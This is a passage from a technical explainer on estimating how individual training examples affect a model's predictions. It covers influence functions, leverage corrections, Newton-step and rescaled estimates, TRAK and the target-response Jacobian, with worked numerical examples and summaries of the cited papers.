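$$\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla\ell_j(\hat\theta(w)) + w\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta(w)) = 0 .$$

Now differentiate this equation with respect to $w$. The weight appears inside $\hat\theta(w)$ and also in front of the last gradient, so the derivative has two parts. At $w=1$ they are

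$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw} + \nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dw} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss (the letter stood for the hat matrix in the previous section). Deletion takes the weight from 1 to 0, a change of −1. Extrapolating in a straight line gives $\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$, and multiplying by the gradient of the query gives the influence function estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

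$$\Delta_i \approx \nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

As in the example of the second-hand chairs, the parameters move further in directions where the total loss is flat than in directions where it curves steeply. The estimate uses two straight-line approximations, one for how the parameters change as the training example's weight falls and one for how the query changes as the parameters move.

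Influence functions are an old tool of robust statistics, the study of how a few bad observations distort an estimate. Koh and Liang brought them into wide use in machine learning in 2017. The main obstacle was the size of the Hessian $H$, which would have 69 billion entries for the single adapted weight matrix described earlier, with its roughly 262,000 trainable parameters. Koh and Liang avoid forming the full matrix by solving $Hs = \nabla\phi$ for the vector $s$ with methods that need only products of $H$ with other vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. The estimate for each training example is the dot product of $s$ with $\nabla\ell_i$, so the equation needs to be solved only once for the whole training set.

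### What the derivation assumes

The derivation differentiates a gradient, so the loss has to be twice differentiable. It sets the gradient of the total loss to zero, so training must have reached a minimum. It also inverts $H$, so the loss must curve upwards in every direction.

Koh and Liang tested the estimate first with a model for which these assumptions held, and then with some of the assumptions violated. The first model was a logistic regression trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimates, the predicted changes in the loss on a misclassified test image closely matched the actual changes after retraining.

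Koh and Liang tested influence functions on a loss that is not smooth, the hinge loss of a support vector machine. This loss is zero for examples on the right side of a margin and rises in a straight line on the other side. Its second derivative is zero on both parts, so the Hessian does not reflect how near an example is to the kink, and the estimates were far too large. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but replaced the hinge with a smooth curve when calculating influence, which gave a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual changes.

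The hardest case was a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged after 500,000 training steps. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so the loss curved downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang added a positive constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which is called damping and has the same effect on the formula as a ridge penalty. For the 100 images with the largest estimates, the correlation with the measured changes was 0.86. But they measured those changes by removing each image and continuing training from the existing parameters, which avoids most of the randomness of training a new network from the start.

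### The missing factor

In least squares all three assumptions hold, and the influence function still gives the wrong answer. The loss gradient of example $i$ is $-x_ie_i$ and the Hessian is $X^\top X$, so the estimated change in the parameters is

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx -(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,e_i .$$

The exact identity has the same expression divided by $1-h_i$. For any prediction of the model, therefore,

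$$\text{influence estimate} = (1-h_i)\times\text{exact effect}.$$

The estimate always has the right sign. It is also always too small, unless the effect is zero, and the error is worst for examples with high leverage. Here are the estimates for the five-point example with targets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15:

| Position | Leverage | Prediction at 10: estimate | Prediction at 10: exact | Prediction at 4: estimate | Prediction at 4: exact |
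|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | +0.128 | +0.206 | −0.160 | −0.258 |
| 2 | 0.28 | +0.008 | +0.011 | −0.040 | −0.056 |
| 3 | 0.22 | +0.032 | +0.041 | +0.080 | +0.103 |
| 4 | 0.20 | +0.200 | +0.250 | +0.200 | +0.250 |
| 10 | 0.92 | −0.368 | −4.600 | −0.080 | −1.000 |

Deleting the point at 10 changes the prediction there by 4.6, but the estimated change is 0.368, too small by a factor of 12.5. The estimates still rank the points correctly for that prediction, but not for the prediction at position 4. There, the point at 10 ties for third by estimated size, although deleting it has about four times the effect of deleting any other point.

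The influence function estimates the effect of deletion poorly here because it measures the rate of change at full weight, where the line is most stable. If the point at 10 loses a fraction $t$ of its weight, the prediction there changes by exactly $-0.368\,t/(1-0.92\,t)$. The change is −0.34 at half weight and −1.93 at a tenth of the original weight, so more than half of the total change comes from removing the last tenth. With only that tenth left, the example still supplies about half of the curvature that determines the slope.

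Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the machine learning literature had generally treated influence functions as accurate for linear models. They prove that omitting the leverage factor can make an influence function rank the wrong example first. In their construction, only two training examples have noise, and the query is a weighted average of those two. If their leverages differ, then for some ratio of the two noise terms the influence function does not rank the most influential example first. Estimates can correlate well with true effects across the whole dataset and still be wrong about the extreme examples, which investigators are usually looking for.

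Self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, has the same weakness. In least squares it equals $h_ie_i^2$, the product of leverage and squared residual. Koh and Liang used self-influence to look for mislabelled emails in a spam dataset after flipping 10% of the 4,147 training labels. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset with fewer inspections than checking them in order of training loss, highest first.

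But the score can also miss an obvious outlier. In the five-point example, self-influence is only 0.15 for the outlier at 10, compared with 0.24 for the point at 1 and 0.20 for the point at 4. Yet deleting the point at 10 raises its own loss by 12.4, while deleting the point at 1 raises its own loss by 0.5. Both straight-line approximations fail here because the parameters move much further than estimated and the loss grows with the square of the error.

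### The Newton step

Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to it at the current point and jumping to the quadratic's minimum. Apply it to the loss on the remaining examples, starting from $\hat\theta$. The gradient there is $-\nabla\ell_i$, because with example $i$ included the gradients sum to zero. The Hessian is $H-H_i$, where $H_i$ is the curvature that example $i$ contributed. A single jump gives the Newton step estimate:

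$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx (H-H_i)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i .$$

This estimate differs from the influence function only in subtracting $H_i$. When the loss is quadratic, one Newton step reaches the minimum exactly, so in least squares the estimate is the leave-one-out identity.

In logistic regression, let $p_i$ be the predicted probability that example $i$ has label 1. The residual is $e_i = y_i-p_i$, the loss gradient is $-x_ie_i$, and $H_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$. Since $H_i$ is again a multiple of $x_ix_i^\top$, the Sherman–Morrison formula works as before:

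$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx -\frac{H^{-1}x_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i .$$

This $h_i$ is the generalised leverage. Like ordinary leverage, it lies between 0 and 1, and its sum over the training examples is at most the number of parameters. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images, so the average leverage was at most about 0.14, which helps explain why their estimates matched retraining so closely.

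In *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, Pregibon (1981) developed diagnostics that use such estimates to find outlying responses and extreme inputs. They require almost no extra computation, because fitting the model already produces the quantities they need, including $H^{-1}$. Statistical software still offers them. *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, a manual page for the commercial statistics package SAS, gives the same one-step formula, including the division by $1-h_i$.

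The manual also warns that an example's leverage can fall sharply when its predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. An example with very unusual inputs can therefore have low leverage because the model is confident about it. Unlike ordinary leverage, generalised leverage depends on the targets, because they affect the fitted probabilities. If a model gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong label, the example's residual is nearly as large as possible, but its leverage is usually very small.

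The Newton step is not exact for logistic regression, even in a model with only an intercept. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 examples have label 1. Every example then has a leverage of 0.001. Deleting one of the two positives halves the odds, so the intercept, which is the logarithm of the odds, changes by −0.693. The influence function gives −0.500 and the Newton step −0.5005. Dividing by $1-h_i$ hardly helps because the error comes from the change in curvature per example, $p(1-p)$, which falls by half as the intercept moves. The documentation of statsmodels, a statistics library for Python, similarly warns that one-step estimates are usually accurate for small changes but too small for large ones. It adds that they still show clearly which observations are influential.

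In models with many parameters, leverage is often the larger source of error. *Newfluence* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies penalised models as the numbers of examples and parameters grow together. It proves that, under conditions including smooth convex losses and normally distributed inputs, the influence function equals $1-h_i$ times the true effect, plus a much smaller error.

They also simulated logistic regressions with twice as many parameters as examples. With a weak penalty, the leverages averaged about 0.69, so the influence estimates would typically be about a third of the true size. The ranking was much less affected. Kendall's rank correlation with the true effects was 0.88, meaning that about 94% of pairs of examples were in the right order, and the corrected estimate raised the correlation to about 1.00. A strong penalty brought the average leverage down to about 0.05,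 and both methods then ranked the examples perfectly. All the inputs came from one normal distribution, which probably kept the leverages fairly similar. Both methods may do worse on real datasets with a few extreme examples.

In an experiment by Koh and Liang, influence functions traced a model's errors to training examples with unusually high leverage. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing most of the children who had not been readmitted. Four children remained, three of them readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. But for a misclassified child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.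 The three readmitted children pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed it away.

Without a penalty, the leverages of those four children must add up to at least 1, because the model has a parameter that only they determine. Their average leverage is therefore at least 0.25, compared with about 0.006 across all patients. The influence function would have understated their effects, but they were so far ahead of the other patients that they would still have ranked highest.

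### Rescaled influence functions

Investigators often want to know the effect of removing a set of examples. Influence estimates for single examples can simply be added up, whereas a Newton step for a set requires a new matrix inverse each time. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, compromise by taking the Newton step for each example separately and adding the results. For a set $T$,

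$$\hat\theta_{-T}-\hat\theta \approx \sum_{i\in T}(H-H_i)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i .$$

In logistic regression, each term in the sum is the ordinary influence estimate divided by $1-h_i$, which is why the sum is called a rescaled influence function. For a single example, the sum is the Newton step.

Once $H^{-1}$ is available, computing the leverages takes little extra work, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found the additional running time negligible. Without the inverse, the correction takes more computation. Koh and Liang's shortcut solves one system of equations per query, but computing leverages the same way would require solving one per training example.

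The experiments use six datasets, each with two classes:

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Dimensions | Dimensions per example | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | natural or artificial sound | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 | 83.0% |
| CatDog | cat or dog | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 80.9% |
| AutoTruck | car or truck | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 | 92.7% |
| DogFish | dog or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 | 98.3% |
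| Enron | spam or ordinary email | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 | 96.1% |
| IMDB | positive or negative film review | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 | 87.7% |

Every model was a logistic regression on frozen features. For the sounds, images and reviews, a pretrained network turned each item into a fixed list of numbers, and training adjusted only the weights applied to that list. The Enron features were word counts. The average leverage is at most the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples (and never more than 1), so this ratio indicates how much the correction could matter.

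On the first five datasets, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time and refitted the model to a strict stopping criterion. They chose some sets at random, some as clusters of similar examples, and some from the examples with the most extreme influence estimates. For each set they compared the estimated and actual changes in the predicted probabilities on a group of test examples, the loss on that group, and the loss on the original training set.

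The ordinary influence function usually underestimated the changes. The rescaled version was close to the true values in nearly every case and agreed with the full Newton step, although it was visibly less accurate on ESC-50. Even 0.1% of CatDog is about ten examples, so these are mostly tests of summed estimates rather than single ones.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that influence estimates for groups were usually too small but correlated well with the actual effects, and it left open why. Rubinstein and Hopkins answer that if most examples have similar leverage, the estimates are all too small by about the same factor, which preserves their ranking, though the ranking may change when leverages differ. On CatDog, different ways of choosing the removed examples produced such different errors that a set with a larger influence estimate sometimes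 had a smaller actual effect. Dividing by $1-h_i$ largely corrected the order.

In two further experiments, Rubinstein and Hopkins varied the amount of leverage. With all 40,000 IMDB reviews, the ordinary and rescaled influence functions gave similar estimates. As the researchers reduced the number of reviews but kept all 512 dimensions, the ordinary estimates became less accurate. The rescaled ones stayed accurate for longer, though they too had errors at the smallest sizes. On DogFish, which has more dimensions than examples, the researchers varied the ridge penalty. The ordinary estimates became accurate only when the penalty was strong, because a strong penalty supplies most of the curvature and deleting an example then hardly changes the Hessian.

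Of their tests, the one with a mislabelled image comes closest to tracing a single bad example. They added a randomly chosen test image from AutoTruck to the training set with the wrong label and trained the model. They then estimated how much removing the image would change the model's log-odds for it, and compared the estimate with the actual change after refitting without the image. Over repeated trials, the rescaled estimates were much closer to the actual changes, while the ordinary ones were usually too small.

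As with the outlier at position 10, an estimate based on the shrunken residual understates the image's effect, so someone screening for poisoned data with ordinary influence functions could overlook it. The experiment doesn't measure how often that would happen, because it starts from an image already known to be bad and doesn't rank it against the other 9,600. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against data poisoning.

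### When the correction is reliable

Rubinstein and Hopkins also prove a limit on the difference between the rescaled influence function and the full Newton step for a set. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The loss on each example is convex.
- No example has too large a gradient, and none supplies nearly all of the curvature in any direction. In logistic regression, this second condition keeps every leverage safely below 1.
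- Different examples have little to do with each other: after scaling by the Hessian, their gradients and curvatures point in nearly perpendicular directions.
- The query does not depend too heavily on the direction of any single example.

The third assumption is plausible for unrelated examples in many dimensions but fails for near-duplicates. The limit also loosens with the square of the number of examples removed. The theorem compares the rescaled estimate with the Newton step, not with a retrained model. For a single deletion these two estimates are identical, so the theorem adds nothing.

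*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) analyses how far each estimate is from the retrained model in logistic regression with $n$ examples and $d$ normally distributed features. When one random example is removed, the typical error of the Newton step is of order $d/n^2$ and that of the influence function is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The removal changes the parameters by an amount of order $\sqrt d/n$, so the influence function's relative error is about $d/n$, which is the average leverage. The Newton step's relative error is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$, or about 45 with 2,048 features.

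The proof requires $d$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt n$. None of the six datasets comes close to meeting that condition (for IMDB, $\sqrt n$ is 200 and $d$ is 512), but Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling when it doesn't hold.

Earlier proofs needed the loss to curve upwards by some minimum amount everywhere. An unpenalised logistic loss does not, because it flattens out as the parameters grow. The newer proof needs this curvature only near the end of the Newton step, so part of it also applies to non-convex losses. For these losses, it guarantees that the loss on the remaining data has a local minimum close to the Newton step estimate. However, a neural network's loss usually has many local minima, and the proof does not guarantee that training would reach this one. The features of a network trained end to end also change with its parameters, so there is no fixed $x_i$ from which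 to compute a leverage.

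## Treating a network's gradients as regression inputs

A neural network's output gradients can substitute for the fixed inputs of a regression. Each training example has an output gradient, which is the list of derivatives that measure how fast the network's output changes as each parameter increases. Close to the trained parameters, the network behaves like a linear regression with these gradients as its inputs.

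### A linear model around the trained parameters

Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the network's output on input $x$, such as the predicted number in a regression or the log-odds in a two-class problem. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of that output with respect to the parameters, taken at the trained values $\hat\theta$. To first order,

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\hat\theta) + g(x)^\top(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

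Both $f$ and $g$ may be very complicated functions of $x$, but the right-hand side is linear in $\theta$. With squared-error loss, subtracting it from the target of training example $i$ gives

$$y_i - f(x_i;\theta) \approx e_i - g_i^\top(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Choosing $\theta$ is now a linear regression. The inputs are the gradients $g_i$, the targets are the current residuals $e_i$, and the coefficients are the changes in the parameters. On the full data the best change is zero, because training has already found the minimum. For the data without example $i$, the leave-one-out identity gives the best change:

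$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx -(G^\top G)^{-1}g_i\,\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = g_i^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g_i ,$$

where $G$ has the gradients as its rows. The identity is exact for the linearised model. For the network it is only as good as the linear approximation, which gets worse as the parameters move.

Gradients can change which examples count as unusual. Take the five positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 again, but replace the straight line with a tiny network, $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If training ended at $a=2$ and $b=1$, the gradients and leverages are:

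| Position | Gradient for $a$ | Gradient for $b$ | Leverage in the network | Leverage in the straight-line fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The network's output has almost levelled off by position 3, so the points at 3, 4 and 10 have nearly the same gradient. The point at 1, rather than the point at 10, now has the high leverage, because it supplies most of the information about $b$. Unlike in linear regression, the leverages also depend on the targets, because training on different targets would have led to different values of $a$ and $b$.

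### The Gauss–Newton matrix

$G^\top G$ is generally not the Hessian of the network's loss. Differentiating the squared-error loss of example $i$ twice gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2\ell_i = g_ig_i^\top - e_i\,\nabla^2 f(x_i;\hat\theta).$$

For squared loss, the Hessian of the loss on example $i$ is the sum of two terms. The first is $g_ig_i^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the network's output $f$ on that example, and it comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the output. The second is $\nabla^2 f$ weighted by the residual, which accounts for the curvature of the output as a function of the parameters. Summing the first terms over all examples gives the Gauss–Newton matrix $G^\top G$, where the rows of $G$ are the $g_i^\top$. For logistic loss, each $g_ig_i^\top$ is multiplied by $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability. Linearising the network sets $\nabla^2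 f$ to zero, so the Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearised model's loss.

This matrix needs only first derivatives and, unlike the full Hessian of Koh and Liang's convolutional network, cannot have negative eigenvalues. It still has no inverse when parameters outnumber examples, because the parameters can then move in some directions without changing the output on any training example. Either damping or reducing the number of dimensions solves this problem.

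The omitted term is small if the residuals are small or the outputs are nearly linear in the parameters, but reaching a minimum of the loss does not guarantee either condition.

### TRAK step by step

TRAK, short for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, applies these ideas to large classifiers. Park and colleagues treat the trained network as a logistic regression on its gradients, then estimate the effect of deleting each training example in five steps.

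The algorithm first linearises the network, which requires a single output. A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 outputs, so Park and colleagues combine them into one. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, they use its log-odds, $f=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The usual loss, $-\log p$, then equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a two-class logistic regression in which every label is 1. The residual of example $i$ is $1-p_i$. Linearising the loss instead works badly because it is a strongly curved function of $f$.

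TRAK then shortens each gradient to $k$ numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix with normally distributed entries. For a 300-million-parameter version of the language model mT5, $k$ was 4,000. Such random projections approximately preserve the dot products between gradients. If the gradients stay fixed during training, they affect the model's outputs only through these dot products. In gradient descent with very small steps, example $i$ changes the output on another example $z$ at a rate of $e_i\,g_i^\top g(z)$.

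For a model of that size, even a projection to about 1,000 dimensions would need a random matrix of more than a terabyte, so the software generates the matrix's entries as needed. Increasing the projection dimension $k$ improves the linear datamodeling score only up to a point, after which the score falls, perhaps because a smaller $k$ acts as a form of regularisation.

In the third step, TRAK applies the logistic leave-one-out formula to the shortened gradients, written $\tilde g$. The estimated effect of deleting example $i$ on the log-odds for $z$ is

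$$\hat\Delta_i = -\,\tilde g(z)^\top(\tilde G^\top\tilde G)^{-1}\tilde g_i\,(1-p_i).$$

Pregibon's formula has weights of $p_i(1-p_i)$ inside the matrix and a division by $1-h_i$. TRAK omits both.

Training is random, so the fourth step averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. TRAK averages the residuals $1-p_i$ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages. The models do not have to be fully independent. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the linear datamodeling score was 0.355 with 100 separately trained models and 0.329 with 100 checkpoints saved from only five training runs.

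The last step, soft thresholding, shrinks every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero. This step reflects an earlier finding that a prediction often depends on only a few training examples. Park and colleagues kept 1,000 nonzero scores per test image on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1,300 images in each. Thresholding helped on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 but not on their two-class tasks.

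To see which parts matter, they changed the formula one component at a time on a dataset of cats and dogs:

| Version | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| TRAK without thresholding | 0.499 |
| Multiplying before averaging over models | 0.416 |
| Adding the $p_i(1-p_i)$ weights | 0.403 |
| Removing the residual | 0.391 |
| Removing the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which many training examples have large gradients, because no single example has much effect there. Without it, the score mostly measures how similar two gradients are. Gradient similarity, like text similarity, is therefore a poor substitute for estimating the effect of deleting an example.

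### Output gradients and loss gradients

TRAK keeps the output gradient $g_i$ and the residual $e_i$ separate until the end. The loss gradient combines them, since for the usual losses it equals $-e_ig_i$. Using loss gradients as the rows of the design matrix is convenient because training software already computes them, but it scales each row by its residual. The resulting diagonal entries are therefore not the leverages of the output gradients, even though they look like leverages and add up to the number of parameters.

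The straight-line fit to the five points with targets 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15 shows the difference. Here the output gradient is simply the input, so ordinary leverage comes from the output gradients. The next column uses loss gradients throughout, and the last gives self-influence, which combines the loss gradients with the ordinary Hessian:

| Position | Residual | Leverage from output gradients | "Leverage" from loss gradients | Self-influence |
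|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 10 | +0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The point at 4 has the lowest ordinary leverage, but its large residual gives it the third-highest loss-gradient leverage. The point at 2 falls from third in ordinary leverage to last in loss-gradient leverage. The point at 1 has the highest self-influence. Halving every residual cuts self-influence to a quarter but leaves the loss-gradient leverages unchanged, because the residuals shrink in both the row and the matrix. Both measures are zero for an example with a residual of zero.

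This distinction affects how to interpret a test of whether leverage indicates influence. The leave-one-out effect and a score built from loss gradients both contain the residual, so they may correlate even if ordinary leverage contributes nothing.

It is easy to miss that papers use "leverage" for different quantities. Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, study networks that simulate fluid flow and use "self-leverage" for the diagonal of the influence function, which contains loss gradients. Fadnavis (2026), in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, uses leverage to set the width of prediction intervals. In that paper, "gradient leverage" comes from the linearised model and describes how uncertain a prediction is.

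*Robust Analysis of M-Estimators of Nonlinear Models* (Neugebauer, 1996) derives influence functions for nonlinear regression and factors them into an "influence of residual" and an "influence of model". The factorisation works if the second-derivative term averages out, as it does in least squares with symmetric errors, or if that term is dropped, as in the Gauss–Newton matrix. Otherwise the residuals also affect the curvature matrix, so their influence can't be fully separated from the model's.

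### The target-response Jacobian

*Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) defines leverage as the sensitivity of the fitted values to changes in the outcome, which makes sense for any model that one can refit. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, apply this definition to differentiable models in general. Their target-response Jacobian is the matrix

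$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial \hat y_i}{\partial y_j},$$

the rate at which prediction $i$ changes as the target of training example $j$ increases. The prediction may be for a training example or for a new input. In linear regression, $J$ evaluated at the training inputs is the hat matrix. At a new input $x_*$, its entry is $x_*^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_j$, the alignment factor in the leave-one-out formula.

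To calculate $J$, start from the trained parameters, where the gradient of the total loss is zero, and raise the target of example $j$ slightly. The loss gradient of that example changes at a rate $c_j = \partial(\nabla\ell_j)/\partial y_j$, so the parameters must move to bring the total back to zero. They move at the rate $-H^{-1}c_j$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the total loss. Multiplying by the output gradient at the input of prediction $i$, written $g(z_i)$, gives

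$$J_{ij} = -g(z_i)^\top H^{-1}c_j .$$

The three factors describe how changing a training example's target changes the loss gradient, how that changes the parameters, and how the new parameters change the prediction. An influence function follows the same steps but starts by changing the training example's weight in the loss instead of its target.

For squared-error, logistic and Poisson losses, the loss gradient is $-e_jg_j$, and the target appears only in the residual $e_j$. Raising the target by one unit therefore changes the loss gradient by $-g_j$, which has no residual in it. This gives

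$$J_{ij} = g(z_i)^\top H^{-1}g_j .$$

For the same prediction, the influence function estimate of deleting example $j$ is

$$\Delta_j \approx g(z_i)^\top H^{-1}(-e_jg_j) = -J_{ij}\,e_j .$$

That is the identity in the paper's title, apart from the minus sign, which appears because deletion reduces the example's weight. The identity between the influence function and $J$ is exact if training has reached a point where the gradient is zero and $H$ is invertible. It still holds if both use the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of $H$. Even when the identity is exact, the influence function may only approximate the effect of deleting the example.

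To first order, deleting an example has the same effect as moving its target by the residual $e_j$, onto the model's prediction. In linear regression, the exact distance is the left-out residual, $e_j/(1-h_j)$.

With several classes, each training example has a residual for every class. The residual is the example's label for that class, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. The influence is the sum over classes of $J$ times that class's residual. For a language model, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) is one such classification problem, so the influence of a training document is a sum over its tokens and over the possible tokens at each position.

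For some losses, the effect of deleting an example cannot be calculated by scaling its entry in $J$. When a model that predicts a single constant is fitted with absolute-error loss, the best fit is the median. The median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 3. Raising the last value doesn't change the median, so its entry in $J$ is zero, but deleting that value lowers the median to 2.5.

### Examples that the model fits exactly

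The identity implies that an example with zero residual has zero estimated influence on every prediction, however large its entries in $J$. This is often right in linear regression with fewer parameters than examples, such as when a point lies on the line fitted to the others. But a network with enough parameters can fit an example exactly by memorising its target, and deleting a memorised example may change the network's predictions a great deal.

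For example, a linearised model with more parameters than examples might be trained with a tiny ridge penalty on two examples. Their targets are 1 and −1, and their gradients have length 1 and dot product 0.5. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the model's predictions approach the targets, so both residuals and every influence estimate approach zero. But a model fitted to the second example alone predicts −0.5 for the first, so deleting the first example changes the prediction for it by −1.5.

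The leave-one-out identity still gives the right answer in this case. As the residual $e_i$ goes to zero, the leverage $h_i$ goes to 1, and the ratio $e_i/(1-h_i)$ approaches 1.5 because the residual and $1-h_i$ are both proportional to the penalty, which cancels. An influence function omits the leverage correction, the division by $1-h_i$, so its estimate of a memorised example's effect wrongly goes to zero.

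Classifiers rarely reach a residual of exactly zero, because that would require a predicted probability of 1, but the estimates still shrink as the model becomes more confident. Geertsema and Geertsema trained a digit classifier whose median predicted probability for the correct class was about 0.92 on training images, leaving a residual of about 0.08.

### Testing the predicted changes

Geertsema and Geertsema tested $J$ on four main datasets: Friedman #1 (a synthetic regression problem), MAGIC (telescope events), HIGGS (particle collisions), and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each network had a single hidden layer. They changed one training target at a time, refitted the network, and compared the actual change in each prediction with the estimates from $J$ and from influence. An $R^2$ of 1 means that the estimates match the actual changes in size and direction, while always predicting the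 average change would score 0.

| Dataset | Training examples | Parameters | $J$, full Hessian | $J$, Gauss–Newton | Influence, full Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 | 2,000 | 769 | 0.998 | 0.928 | −0.416 |
| MAGIC | 14,265 | 769 | 1.000 | 0.949 | −0.203 |
| HIGGS | 1,000,000 | 3,841 | 0.991 | 0.956 | −0.208 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | about 41,000 | 0.924 | 0.739 | −0.203 |

In trained networks, dropping the second-derivative term lowers $R^2$ by 0.04 to 0.07 on the three tabular datasets and by 0.19 on the digits, as the two columns for $J$ show.

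These experiments changed targets rather than deleting examples, so the negative scores for influence do not mean that it predicts deletions badly. Influence multiplies each entry of $J$ by a residual, and about half the residuals are negative, so it often gives the wrong sign when used to estimate the effect of a target change. On MNIST it also gives the same estimate whichever class a label moves to. TRAK's formula also contains the residual, so Geertsema and Geertsema expect it to have the same trouble with changed targets, though they did not test it.

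They also tested a larger change using California house prices, which are capped at about $500,000 in the data for 965 of 20,640 districts. They asked how predictions would change if those capped values were 5% to 50% higher. $J$ predicted the result of refitting, with an $R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00, so in this model the linear approximation held even when hundreds of targets changed at once.

These experiments do not test $J$ on anything like a fine-tuned language model. The networks are tiny, and training continued until the gradient was almost exactly zero. Each refit started from the trained parameters, which avoids most of the randomness of training from scratch. For the tabular data, the calculation also used the full Hessian, which has about 15 million entries for HIGGS but would be far too large for a language model.

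Changing a target is also a less natural intervention in a language model. Replacing bad career advice with good advice changes the words the model must predict, but each of those words is also part of the input for predicting the next one. $J$ covers only the change in targets.

### Leverage above 1

The diagonal of $J$ at the training inputs is a leverage for nonlinear models, which statisticians studied well before machine learning researchers did. *Generalized Leverage and its Applications* (Wei, Hu and Fung, 1998) derives an explicit formula for a broad class of estimators that includes maximum likelihood. *Influence diagnostics in Birnbaum-Saunders nonlinear regression models* (2009) gives it as a product of the same three factors as $J$, and notes that generalised leverage does not depend on how the model is parameterised. Rescaling a network's weights without changing the functions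 it can represent would therefore leave every leverage the same. Damping removes this invariance because it adds the same constant to every parameter's diagonal entry, whatever the parameter's scale.

St. Laurent and Cook (1992), in *Leverage and superleverage in nonlinear regression*, found that an observation's leverage can exceed the usual limit of 1 in a nonlinear model, which they call superleverage. Raising a target by a small amount then raises its fitted value by more. Neugebauer points out that this makes it unclear what counts as a large leverage. Hoaglin and Welsch's threshold of twice the average relied on leverages that add up to the number of parameters.

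Whether the limit holds depends on the curvature matrix. SAS's *The NLIN Procedure*, a software manual page for nonlinear regression, offers two versions:

$$h_i^{\text{tangential}} = g_i^\top(G^\top G)^{-1}g_i, \qquad h_i^{\text{Jacobian}} = g_i^\top\Big(G^\top G-\sum_j e_j\nabla^2 f_j\Big)^{-1}g_i .$$

Tangential leverage, which uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, is the ordinary leverage of the linearised model and always lies between 0 and 1. Jacobian leverage uses the full Hessian and equals the diagonal of $J$. According to the manual, the two agree only if the model fits the data exactly or can be made linear by reparameterising it. St Laurent and Cook (1993), in *Leverage, local influence and curvature in nonlinear regression*, relate this condition to the model's curvature in the direction of the residuals.

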